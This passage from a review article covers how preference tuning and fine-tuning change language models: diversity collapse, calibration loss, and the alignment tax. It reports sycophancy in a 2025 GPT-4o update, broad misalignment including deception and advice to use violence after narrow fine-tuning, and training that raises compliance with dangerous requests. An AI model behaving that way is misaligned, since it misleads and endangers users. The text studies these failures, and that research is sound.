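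Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, even though a heavier penalty keeps the result closer to the starting model. They argue that the penalty uses one coefficient to reward the model both for writing text that is probable under the starting model and for spreading its probability over many answers, so a developer who weakens the first reward also weakens the second. They therefore give the two rewards separate weights. When the weight on spread is 1, two answers that start out equally likely end up in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.

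Sharpening can be an improvement. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of the disagreement was probably random error. If 40% of raters misread a sum, a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time, just as a majority vote is better than a randomly chosen juror. If the raters were choosing between two good synonyms or two views on taxation, the same sharpening would remove variety worth keeping. The formula gives the same result in both cases. It also describes the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of that.

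### Where variety falls during training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the loss in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Their RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than their SFT models but gave less varied answers. The drop in variety was clear in summarisation, but there was no meaningful difference in the instruction-following task.

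In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked how varied the answers of Olmo 3, an open family of 7-billion-parameter models, were at every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used a separate model to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. Two branches went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Think branch learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while the Instruct branch learned to answer directly from examples from a wider range of sources. A third branch, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning straight to the pretrained model. The changes below are in percentage points, with the pretrained model's variety set at 100%.

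| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses in this table came from SFT, which involves no preferences, so the split-preference formula can't explain them. DPO did reduce variety substantially in the Instruct branch, as the formula predicts, but in the Think branch there was little left to remove. Reinforcement learning alone hardly reduced variety on average, but it could reduce it sharply on individual tasks. On GSM8K, it removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety in the Instruct branch.

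The Instruct branch started its SFT from the Think model after SFT, not from the pretrained model. That Think model had only 38% of its variety left, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the range of the training data largely determines where variety falls. Their results fit that explanation, but the two branches differ in their starting points as well as their data. They ruled out reasoning before answering as the cause, because suppressing it made the Think models less accurate but left the variety of their final answers almost unchanged.

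The answers converged in meaning, though their wording often stayed as varied or sometimes became more varied. In creative writing, the pretrained model's 16 stories were as varied as about 6.9 entirely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A reader would notice the lost variety only by comparing several stories.

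Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, since a model that gets a problem wrong in five ways is more varied than one that gets it right every time. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on IFEval, so most of it was real narrowing. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% remained, so most of the fall was an improvement.

SFT can also increase variety, or reduce it where a model has too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

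C = Σ P(y)², summed over all answers y

The ratio is the model's C divided by the C of the people it is supposed to represent. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. In the two-answer example, a population split 60 to 40 has C = 0.52 and the tuned model has C = 0.97, so the ratio is about 1.9.

Skobelev and colleagues trained four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, the ratios for all four came close to 1. They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, counting partial similarity as well as exact matches. The starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers, and SFT moved the ratios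 towards 1 from both sides. They also proved that the gap in C can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that learns the human distribution well enough must also learn its variety.

This is compatible with the collapse in Olmo 3. SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its examples, and examples from two other language models are likely to be less varied than answers from thousands of survey respondents. SFT can therefore reduce variety or restore it, depending on the examples. But restoring it is easier for survey answers and short programs, where many people have answered the same question, than for most chatbot requests, for which nobody has a thousand human replies.

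### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it. For example, a model that recommends meat dishes by default might still plan a good vegan dinner when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether tuning a model towards one side of a disagreement preserves its steerability, meaning how faithfully it adopts a perspective when the prompt tells it to.

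Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable courses of action, one for each end of a cultural value, such as putting the individual or the group first. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve runs per model. They then asked held-out questions, first without mentioning a perspective and then with a description of one end and an instruction to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both ends.

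Early in the first pass through the SFT data, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 were already choosing the trained side on nearly every neutral question. Steerability, which had been high, declined as training continued. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. The loss extended to questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had the same effects, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model made the loss of steerability worse.

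The formula for split preferences explains the one-sided default but not this loss. It applies to each prompt separately, so a model could in theory give one answer to a neutral question 98% of the time and still switch sides when told to. Dierking and colleagues found that in most failures the model also could not identify which answer expressed the requested view, even when asked only that. This suggests that most failures were not cases where the model recognised the right answer but declined to give it.

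Some models that no longer chose the opposing side's option in multiple-choice questions could still argue for that side in writing, although further training weakened this ability too. The experiment is deliberately extreme, since every training example pushes the model in one direction. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that commercial models, which are trained for a mixture of aims, lose steerability to the same degree.

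### Confidence after RLHF

The sharpening that removes variety can also make a model's stated probabilities misleading. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities imply, for example 80% of the time when it gives them a probability of 0.8. The usual summary sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b |

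Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives accuracy and calibration before and after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. On a subset of MMLU, however, the calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The probabilities the model assigned to its answers had differed from its actual accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average, and after RLHF they differed by about 7.

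Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident without lowering its accuracy. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 on each of a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. If tuning raises that probability to 0.98 on every question without changing the answers, accuracy is still 60%, but the model now overstates its chance of being right by 38 percentage points. Anyone who used these probabilities to choose which answers to check by hand would miss most of the errors.

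GPT-4 is long out of date, and the exams and the calibration test used different questions, so the comparison is rough. The damage may also be partly reversible. Slocum and colleagues note that raising the sampling temperature works well on multiple-choice questions, because it flattens the probabilities without changing their order. In longer answers, temperatures above 1 soon produce garbled text, so raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety of a model's stories.

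### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what went wrong. Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, including ones for mathematics, programming and general helpfulness, and the results looked good. The small share of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead because the test and trial results were good.

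The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. This is plausible, because people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. It would also explain why the user trial did not reveal the problem, since the trial measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. But OpenAI published no scores from before and after the update, and outsiders could not repeat the analysis, so the account is good evidence of what the tests missed but weaker evidence of the cause.

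The case also shows that any list of behaviours can leave out the one that changes. CapTrack's tests of default behaviour cover refusals, scope and style, but not whether a model agrees with a user who is wrong, so the update might have passed those tests too.

### Broad bad behaviour after narrow training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence for quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For anyone measuring capability loss, it raises the question of whether the model has become misaligned or only less competent.

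Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate the two. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Two judge models score the answers. Items on the same subject as the tuning data don't count, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. For each behaviour, the shift is

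shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. Dividing by the largest possible increase matters most for deception, which the benchmark's prompts often provoke even from an untuned model. Gemma-4-31B had a deception shift of 0.43, but its deception rate rose by only 12 percentage points, from about 70%.

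Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, most of which consisted of wrong or harmful answers on one subject. The average shift over all behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. They also tested each model on science questions, school maths and instruction following before and after fine-tuning.

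If incompetence explained the bad behaviour, the models that lost the most capability should have shown the largest shifts. This check matters most for the four behaviours where judges compare the answer with a reference, because a model could fail those through ignorance. The correlations between the shift and the change in capability were −0.27 for hallucination, −0.07 for sycophancy, −0.16 for deception and −0.04 for discrimination. All have the sign this explanation predicts, but even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

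A second comparison supports the same conclusion. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. Across the four behaviours, the average shift was 0.261 with bad answers and −0.023 with good ones. Capability fell by 1.4 points with bad answers and rose by 0.1 with good ones, a difference too small to explain the gap in behaviour. The prompts and training settings were the same, so the gap came from the content of the answers.

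The evidence is weaker for individual models. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift and the largest drop in capability, 6.7 points, and Domingues and colleagues warn that its result may be confounded. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability, 5.9 points, but its average shift was only 0.217. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures. The judges also excluded incoherent answers. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, with the largest drop, 27 points, in Qwen3-8B.

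A single rate of bad behaviour can mislead as much as a single average score. Many earlier studies asked eight open-ended questions and reported the share of answers that a judge found misaligned. That share tracks the overall size of the shift fairly well, but among pairs of tuned models with identical shares, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination shift was 0.18.

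Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest example of how much a capability score can miss. Its capability fell by an average of 1.7 points over the 13 datasets, a loss many developers would accept. But on prompts that invite abuse, the share of its coherent answers that the judges marked as abusive rose from 0.5% to about 31%.

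## Does preference tuning cost ability?

Researchers disagree about whether training a model towards human preferences has to make it less capable. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping a model aligned while it repeatedly improves itself, treats the trade-off between capability and alignment as fundamental. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the loss of capability, known as the alignment tax, as expected and deliberately accepted by developers in exchange for safety and helpfulness. Other researchers think that better data or algorithms can remove most of the loss. An online essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that some alignment methods make a model more capable.

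*SAHOO* presents the trade-off as a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can improve one goal without giving up some of the other. Almost any two goals have such a frontier, so its existence doesn't show that today's models have reached it.

Part of the dispute is about what to compare the tuned model with. Most papers subtract its score from the starting model's. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in that discussion forum's wiki, instead defines the tax as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system rather than an unaligned alternative. For a safe chatbot, the alternative is a chatbot trained just as hard to be useful, without regard to safety. Suppose a starting model scores 60 on some test, the safe chatbot scores 70 and the purely useful one would have scored 73. Alignment has then raised the score by 10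 points compared with the starting model, or lowered it by 3 compared with the purely useful chatbot.

### The case for a negative tax

The essay's main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is better behaved and far more useful than its pretrained base model. Every leading developer has adopted RLHF, probably more for commercial reasons than from fear of dangerous AI, which suggests that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The essay also quotes Bai and colleagues, who claim that RLHF improved their large models but reduced the performance of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Its other example is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that was better than its predecessors at multi-step problems and harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

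These examples show that safety and usefulness can improve together. They are weaker evidence about ability, because a pretrained model only continues text, and much of what RLHF adds is an easier way to use abilities the model already had. RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice exams in OpenAI's report. The essay attributes o1's improvement to rewards for each step of its reasoning, which is a different method from tuning on preferences between whole answers.

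A sharper objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that raters in RLHF usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the benefit may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. If a developer told raters to ignore harm, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse less. The essay's writers replied that refusals account for little of the difference between GPT-4 and its pretrained version. That is probably true, but it again compares GPT-4 with the pretrained model, while the objection was about a GPT-4 trained only to be helpful.

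Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make the average AI system more capable while a safe advanced system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. Measuring one tuned model can show whether the tuning lowered particular abilities, and by how much, but it can't settle that wider question.

### Young's geometric account

Young (2026) defines the alignment tax mathematically in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one particular direction, v, makes the model's behaviour safer. Each ability also has a direction, c, along which a small movement raises the score on that ability fastest. Both v and c are vectors of length 1.

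Tuning moves the point by some amount δ. The KL penalty limits the length of this movement to a budget B. The safety gain is the part of δ that lies along v, and the change in ability is the part that lies along c. If α is the angle between v and c, the largest safety gain that goes with a given change in ability is

safety gain = (ability change) · cos α + sin α · √( B² − (ability change)² )

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space of ability directions. With a single ability, the rate is cos² α. The table lists its value for five angles.

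| Angle between safety and ability | Tax rate | Ability change at the largest safety gain, B | Safety gain with ability held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +B | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | B |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5B | 0.87B |
| 180° | 1 | −B | 0 |

The tax rate uses the square of the cosine, which removes its sign, so the rate is the same at 60° and 120° even though maximising safety raises ability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. At 0°, the formula reduces to a safety gain equal to the ability gain, so the two rise together, although Young calls the trade-off there "linear and unavoidable". Safety and ability conflict only when the angle is above 90°. The tax rate is therefore better read as a measure of how strongly safety tuning affects an ability, whether it improves or reduces it.

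With the sign restored, the geometry is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Young derives a negative tax for cases where improving an ability also moves the model towards safety. At 120°, a developer who accepts 13% less safety can keep all of the ability, which supports those who think the tax is avoidable.

Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Two unrelated directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so m unrelated abilities add about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 abilities in 4,096 dimensions that is about 2.4%, and it shrinks as models grow wider. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and may remain in larger models. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling what a reader believes and which framing will move them. A researcher could tell the two kinds of overlap apart by plotting the tax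 on each task against model size, since the tax should keep falling if the overlap comes from limited dimensions and level off if it comes from the task.

Young reports no experiments, and says the theory's fit with earlier findings isn't evidence for it, since any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them. The theory also assumes that the movement is small and that the directions stay fixed. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares the internal effects of six preference-tuning methods on three model architectures, gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. DPO and a related method, ORPO, often rotated or weakened the features that encode preferences, while PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, largely preserved the original geometry. These findings concern internal structure, and don't show which method reduces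 ability more.

### One round of DPO, three different outcomes

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured how one kind of preference tuning affected performance on three tasks. The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B after supervised fine-tuning on 862 examples about American company filings. Yuan then tuned add-on weights equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters on 549 preference pairs. In 171 of them, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. In the other 378, GPT-4o-mini wrote both answers. The preferred one was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a version of about 90 words without the numbers, dates and section references.

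The training used a variant of DPO that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, |y|. Without this step, the model could have won most of the comparisons on length alone. The reward margin is then

m = β · { (1/|y⁺|) · log [ P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x) ] − (1/|y⁻|) · log [ P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ] }

with β at 0.5, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ(m) − 0.5 · (1/|y⁺|) · log P(y⁺ | x)

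The second part of the loss, a retention term, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. It keeps that answer from becoming less probable.

Each task had 160 questions. In extraction, the model had to return a company's ticker symbol, a section of the filing and a date. In the tool-call task, it had to name a tool and fill in its arguments in JSON, a standard data format. In routing, it had to assign a query to one of five categories by writing a label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds. Before running six of them, Yuan settled on the analysis, including a 5-point tolerance for an equivalence test.

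| Task | Before, % | After, % | Change, points | 90% interval over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Extraction passed the equivalence test. Over all eight runs, the models lost 22 right answers on it and gained 15. On tool calls they lost 45 and gained none, but the starting model had already answered 158 of the 160 questions correctly, so there was little to gain. The loss on tool calls is real, and it may exceed the 5-point tolerance, because the interval extends slightly beyond it. Routing got much worse in every run, with final accuracies between 49% and 77%.

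An average over the three tasks would have shown a drop of 11.4 points, which describes none of them.

In 35 of the 45 answers lost to tool-call errors, the model chose the right tool but entered the wrong ticker symbol. It chose the wrong tool in 7 and broke the format in only 3. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 losses.

In routing, the models made two kinds of error, and the mix changed during training. The figures are percentages of answers, averaged over the eight runs.

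| Reward margin | Right label | Wrong label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 81.6 | 17.7 | 0.7 |
| About 3 | 58.7 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| About 5 | 62.6 | 24.1 | 13.3 |
| 6.7, at the end | 63.6 | 25.8 | 10.6 |

The answers without a valid label often used an invented one, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which has the right style but isn't among the five options. This problem peaked partway through and then partly receded, while wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. Even if every invented label at the end stood for a correct judgement, final accuracy would be only about 74%, nearly 20 points lower than at the start. A changed format can therefore explain at most about a third of the routing loss. Intended refusals don't explain any of it, because Yuan's tasks contained no requests that a safe model should decline.

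### A collapse that the scoring program invented

Strict string matching nearly led to the false conclusion that DPO had destroyed much of the models' skill. Partway through training, at a margin of about 3, the eight models' average accuracy under strict matching was 61.6%, compared with 97.5% for the starting model. But the models had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan treated these as the same answer, accuracy rose to 98.8%. In one run, 69 of the 72 answers that strict matching rejected were right in substance.

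Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot run and wrote the more lenient rule before training the six new seeds. The short form became less common by the end of training but still appeared in about 9% of answers, so the choice of scoring rule also affected the final result.

The lenient score is the right measure of whether a model can still find the section of a filing. But if another program reads the output and accepts only "Item 1", the short form is a failure for the user, even though the model still has the skill. A developer can fix that kind of failure with a line of code, while a wrong ticker symbol usually goes unnoticed.

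### How the reward margin grew

By the end of Yuan's training, the average reward margin was about 7. The log-probability of the preferred answers had risen by only 0.05 nats per token, while that of the rejected answers had fallen by 14.2 nats per token. The geometric mean of the rejected answers' token probabilities was therefore less than a millionth of its earlier value. At every stage Yuan measured, the fall in the rejected answers accounted for at least 96% of the margin.

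This imbalance arises partly because a probability can't exceed 1. If a token starts at 0.5, its log-probability can rise by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but it can fall without limit. Once the preferred answer has little room to rise, the margin can grow only if the rejected one keeps falling. The retention term also stopped the preferred answers from falling along with the rejected ones. However, the push weakens as the margin m grows, because it is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.001 at a margin of 7.

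In Yuan's training runs, average routing accuracy was lowest at a margin of about 3 and recovered slightly as the margin grew to 7, so a growing margin did not always mean increasing damage. Nearly 9 of the 30 points were lost in the first 20 training steps, perhaps because training began at its full learning rate. Yuan reports that Azar and colleagues (2024) regarded unlimited growth of the margin as DPO's central flaw and designed a loss that bounds it. Pollanen (2026) also found a strong negative correlation (−0.91) between the margin and a Llama model's performance on logic problems, but compared training runs with different values of β, whereas Yuan followed the margin within each run.

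The size of the margin also depends on how precisely the computer stores the weights. Yuan trained the models with 4-bit numbers. When Yuan loaded the same add-on weights onto the original 16-bit model, the final margin was about 3. The writing pairs ended with a larger average margin than the tool-call pairs at 4-bit precision, but a smaller one at 16-bit. Yuan's prediction that the writing pairs would have the larger margin throughout on held-out data was wrong at both precisions. Using the margin to monitor training therefore requires keeping the precision fixed.

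Accuracy did not fully reflect how much less probable the correct answers became. In 16-bit measurements, the probability per token fell by about 65% for the correct tool call, 77% for the correct routing label and 14% for the correct extraction. Yet accuracy on tool calls fell by less than 4 points. Yuan suggests that a rigid format may protect a tool call, because most of its tokens have no plausible alternative. On extraction, Yuan also measured the probability of incorrect answers with a different section or ticker. It fell more than the probability of the correct answers in all eight runs, so the correct answers became more probable relative to those alternatives.

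Yuan attributes the pattern across tasks to the preference pairs, most of which rewarded long prose, which is very different from a one-label answer. The order of the losses fits this explanation, but extraction also calls for a short answer, and the model kept its extraction ability without any extraction examples in the preference data. Extraction may have benefited from sharing company and section names with the training pairs. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

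The preferences may not have caused the damage. The retention term trains the model to write 200-word analyses, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such text might by itself damage performance on a labelling task. In CapTrack's comparison, SFT changed models more than DPO did. Yuan notes that separating the influences would require a run without the retention term. A run with only that term would be just as useful. The study does show that a single round of tuning can ruin one skill and leave another almost intact. But the 30 points are not an estimate of the usual loss from preference tuning, because one author ran the study on one small model with artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart.

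### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Without a retention term, DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Razin and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement, according to Yuan. It is most likely when the two answers are similar in the model's internal representation, because an update that lowers the probability of one then lowers the other's too. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones.

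Suppose a model responds to a dangerous request with one of two refusals, each with probability 0.40, or complies with probability 0.20. A developer prefers the politer refusal and trains on that pair. Afterwards the polite refusal has probability 0.30, the blunt one 0.05 and compliance 0.65. The reward margin, without the factor β, is

log(0.30/0.40) − log(0.05/0.40) = log 6 ≈ 1.79

The model is now much more likely to refuse politely than bluntly, as the developer wanted, but it complies with the dangerous request more than three times as often as before.

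Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to a third refusal that is just as good. Razin and colleagues consider it catastrophic only when the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning, which they demonstrated on refusals. This is a failure of alignment rather than a loss of ability caused by alignment training. But the same mechanism could also reduce ability, for instance if a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem share most of their steps and training makes both less probable.

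Razin and colleagues recommend a retention term as a remedy. In Yuan's experiment, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by at most 0.17 nats per token during training and then recovered. Routing accuracy still collapsed, so preventing displacement on the training pairs did not protect that unrelated task.

### Choosing the preference pairs

Kim and colleagues give the clearest evidence that how much ability a model loses in preference tuning depends on the data. They used DPO to tune two instruction-tuned models on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. For each model and goal, they used either all of the roughly 43,000 comparisons, a random 5% of them, or the 5% that the BALIGN selection method rated least risky. Each table cell shows the drop in mean score on five benchmarks, then the gain in preference accuracy, both in points.

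| Model and goal | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the improvement came from training less. The full set requires about 1,000 weight updates, and a 5% sample requires about 50. Random selection removed 51% to 80% of the drop. It also kept more than four fifths of the gain in preference accuracy for Llama and about half for Qwen.

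BALIGN gives each pair a risk score with three parts. The first is the reference margin, the difference between the starting model's average log probability per token for the preferred answer and for the rejected one. A large difference in either direction counts as risky. The second is the difference in length between the two answers. The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with general training material. Kim and colleagues expected this overlap to interfere with learning the preference.

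To test reference margin, length difference and shared vocabulary separately, they sorted the helpfulness and harmlessness data by each measure, divided it into fifths and trained a Llama model on each fifth. When the data was sorted by reference margin, the model lost 0.08 points of ability after training on the safest fifth and 3.48 after training on the riskiest. The riskiest fifth also produced a smaller gain on the preference, 1.75 points compared with 3.33. With length difference, the ability loss rose from 0.38 to 2.19 points across the fifths, though not steadily. Shared vocabulary had no clear effect on ability loss, but the preference gain fell from 3.80 to 1.67 points. Every fifth contained the same number of pairs, so the amount of training can't explain these differences.

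The reference margin probably matters because DPO measures progress only from the starting model. Every pair begins with a reward margin of zero, even if the model already gives the preferred answer a much higher probability than the rejected one. DPO therefore initially gives such a pair as much weight as any other. Kim and colleagues found these pairs riskier than those where the model favoured the rejected answer.

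BALIGN's advantage over random selection is less certain than it looks in the table. Treating each benchmark score as a simple share of correct answers gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between two mean scores for Llama. The drop of more than 5 points after training on all the pairs is far larger than that, but the gap between BALIGN and random selection is at most 1.23 points. Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they tuned BALIGN's settings for each model. Still, BALIGN had the smaller drop in all four comparisons, so it may well help a little.

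When Llama was trained on all the helpfulness pairs, its score fell by 9.9 points on IFEval, the test of explicit constraints, by 8.6 on school maths and by 2.6 on MMLU. A change in how the model lays out its answers could explain some of the first two drops. It can't explain the MMLU drop, because Kim and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, so a refusal or chatty preamble can't affect the score. With some 14,000 questions, the MMLU drop is more than four standard errors, so Llama did become worse at picking the right option. After the same training, Qwen fell by only 0.5 points on MMLU, which is within the range of chance.

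The answers in HH-RLHF also come from much older models than the two that Kim and colleagues tuned. Training a 2024 model on answers from 2022 may reduce its abilities more than training it on its own best answers, so a developer who sees such drops has reason to check the data before blaming preference tuning itself.

### Safety training and reasoning

The trade-off view is most plausible for safety training, which is meant to stop a model from doing certain things. According to Young's summary, *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that reasoning suffers more than other abilities. Young suggests that reasoning and safety share internal mechanisms, so their directions overlap, but nobody has measured those directions in this case.

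A simpler possibility is that tuning makes each reasoning step slightly less reliable. A long chain of reasoning fails if any essential step fails, so small losses add up. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step problem 61% of the time, but at 98% it does so only 36% of the time. The same damage would barely show on a test that needs one step. A safety-trained model might also refuse some problems or stop reasoning early, and both would lower its score without any loss of skill at the individual steps. Counting refusals, measuring the length of the reasoning and grading individual steps would distinguish these cases.

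Other results suggest that safety training can preserve most of a model's general ability. Mou and colleagues (2025) kept the loss within 1% by training only small add-on weights. Niu and colleagues (2026) restricted the updates to directions that affect general abilities as little as possible. Scores on most benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but maths and programming were among the exceptions. These exceptions fit the finding about reasoning, so an average over many benchmarks may understate the loss for people who use a model mainly for technical work.

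Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data instead of tuning a finished model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for one of them about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between two actions, the ordinary model picked the misaligned one 45% of the time and the altered model 9%. On questions for which they had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference persisted after identical SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 34% of the time and the altered model 9%.

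Tice and colleagues report an average loss of at most 4 percentage points across seven common benchmarks and call it minimal. Many developers would disagree, since 4 points is more than the average drop in half of Kim and colleagues' full-data runs. The comparison matches LessWrong's definition, which sets an aligned model against an otherwise similar model without the alignment work, but the loss isn't forgetting, because the altered model never had the missing ability.

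The recent models in the experiments above whose sizes are known all have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues saw the loss of ability disappear at about 10 billion, so the new measurements can't be used to confirm or refute the claim that large models gain ability from preference tuning. The main evidence against that claim is still InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters but is very old.

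### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have to separate the effect of safety from the effect of further training. It could start from one supervised model and train four versions on the same prompts, with the same number of updates:

- DPO on preferences for helpfulness alone.
- DPO on preferences for both helpfulness and safety.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the combined set.
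- DPO on the combined set with the preferred and rejected labels assigned at random.

The difference between the two correctly labelled DPO versions shows how much ability the model loses to safety training. The supervised version shows how much a model changes when it learns to copy the preferred answers, and the random version shows how much it changes when it is trained without a consistent goal. Any of these effects could have produced Yuan's routing result.

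Each version would need several seeds, and the comparison would have to be repeated at sizes on both sides of 10 billion parameters. Olmo 3 would be a convenient starting point because its developers release the model after each stage of training. The tests should include each question in two forms. In one, the model writes an answer, and in the other, a program compares the probabilities of fixed options. A loss that appears only in the written answers would suggest a problem with format or refusals, and reading those answers would show which. A loss in both forms would be stronger evidence that the model had lost ability.

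A researcher could test Young's theory on the same models. Before training, they would estimate the safety and ability directions in the starting model and publish a prediction of which tasks will show the largest drop in performance.

If the safe version matched the purely helpful one on every task, within a tolerance fixed in advance and at an equal level of helpfulness, that would refute the claim that safety always reduces ability. A gap that persisted at every model size would prove less, because it would show that this method and these data reduce ability, but someone could still find a better method. The case for an unavoidable loss would be strongest for abilities such as persuasion, where the skill a developer wants to keep may be the same one they want to remove.

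## Does distance from the starting model predict the loss?

Finding a lost ability takes many tests, and any set of tests leaves something out. Developers would rather track one number during training and stop when it gets too large. They usually consider the KL divergence from the starting model, because it needs no answer key and most RLHF programs already compute it. It might predict a loss of ability on the target task or on everything else, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

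### Loss on the tuned task

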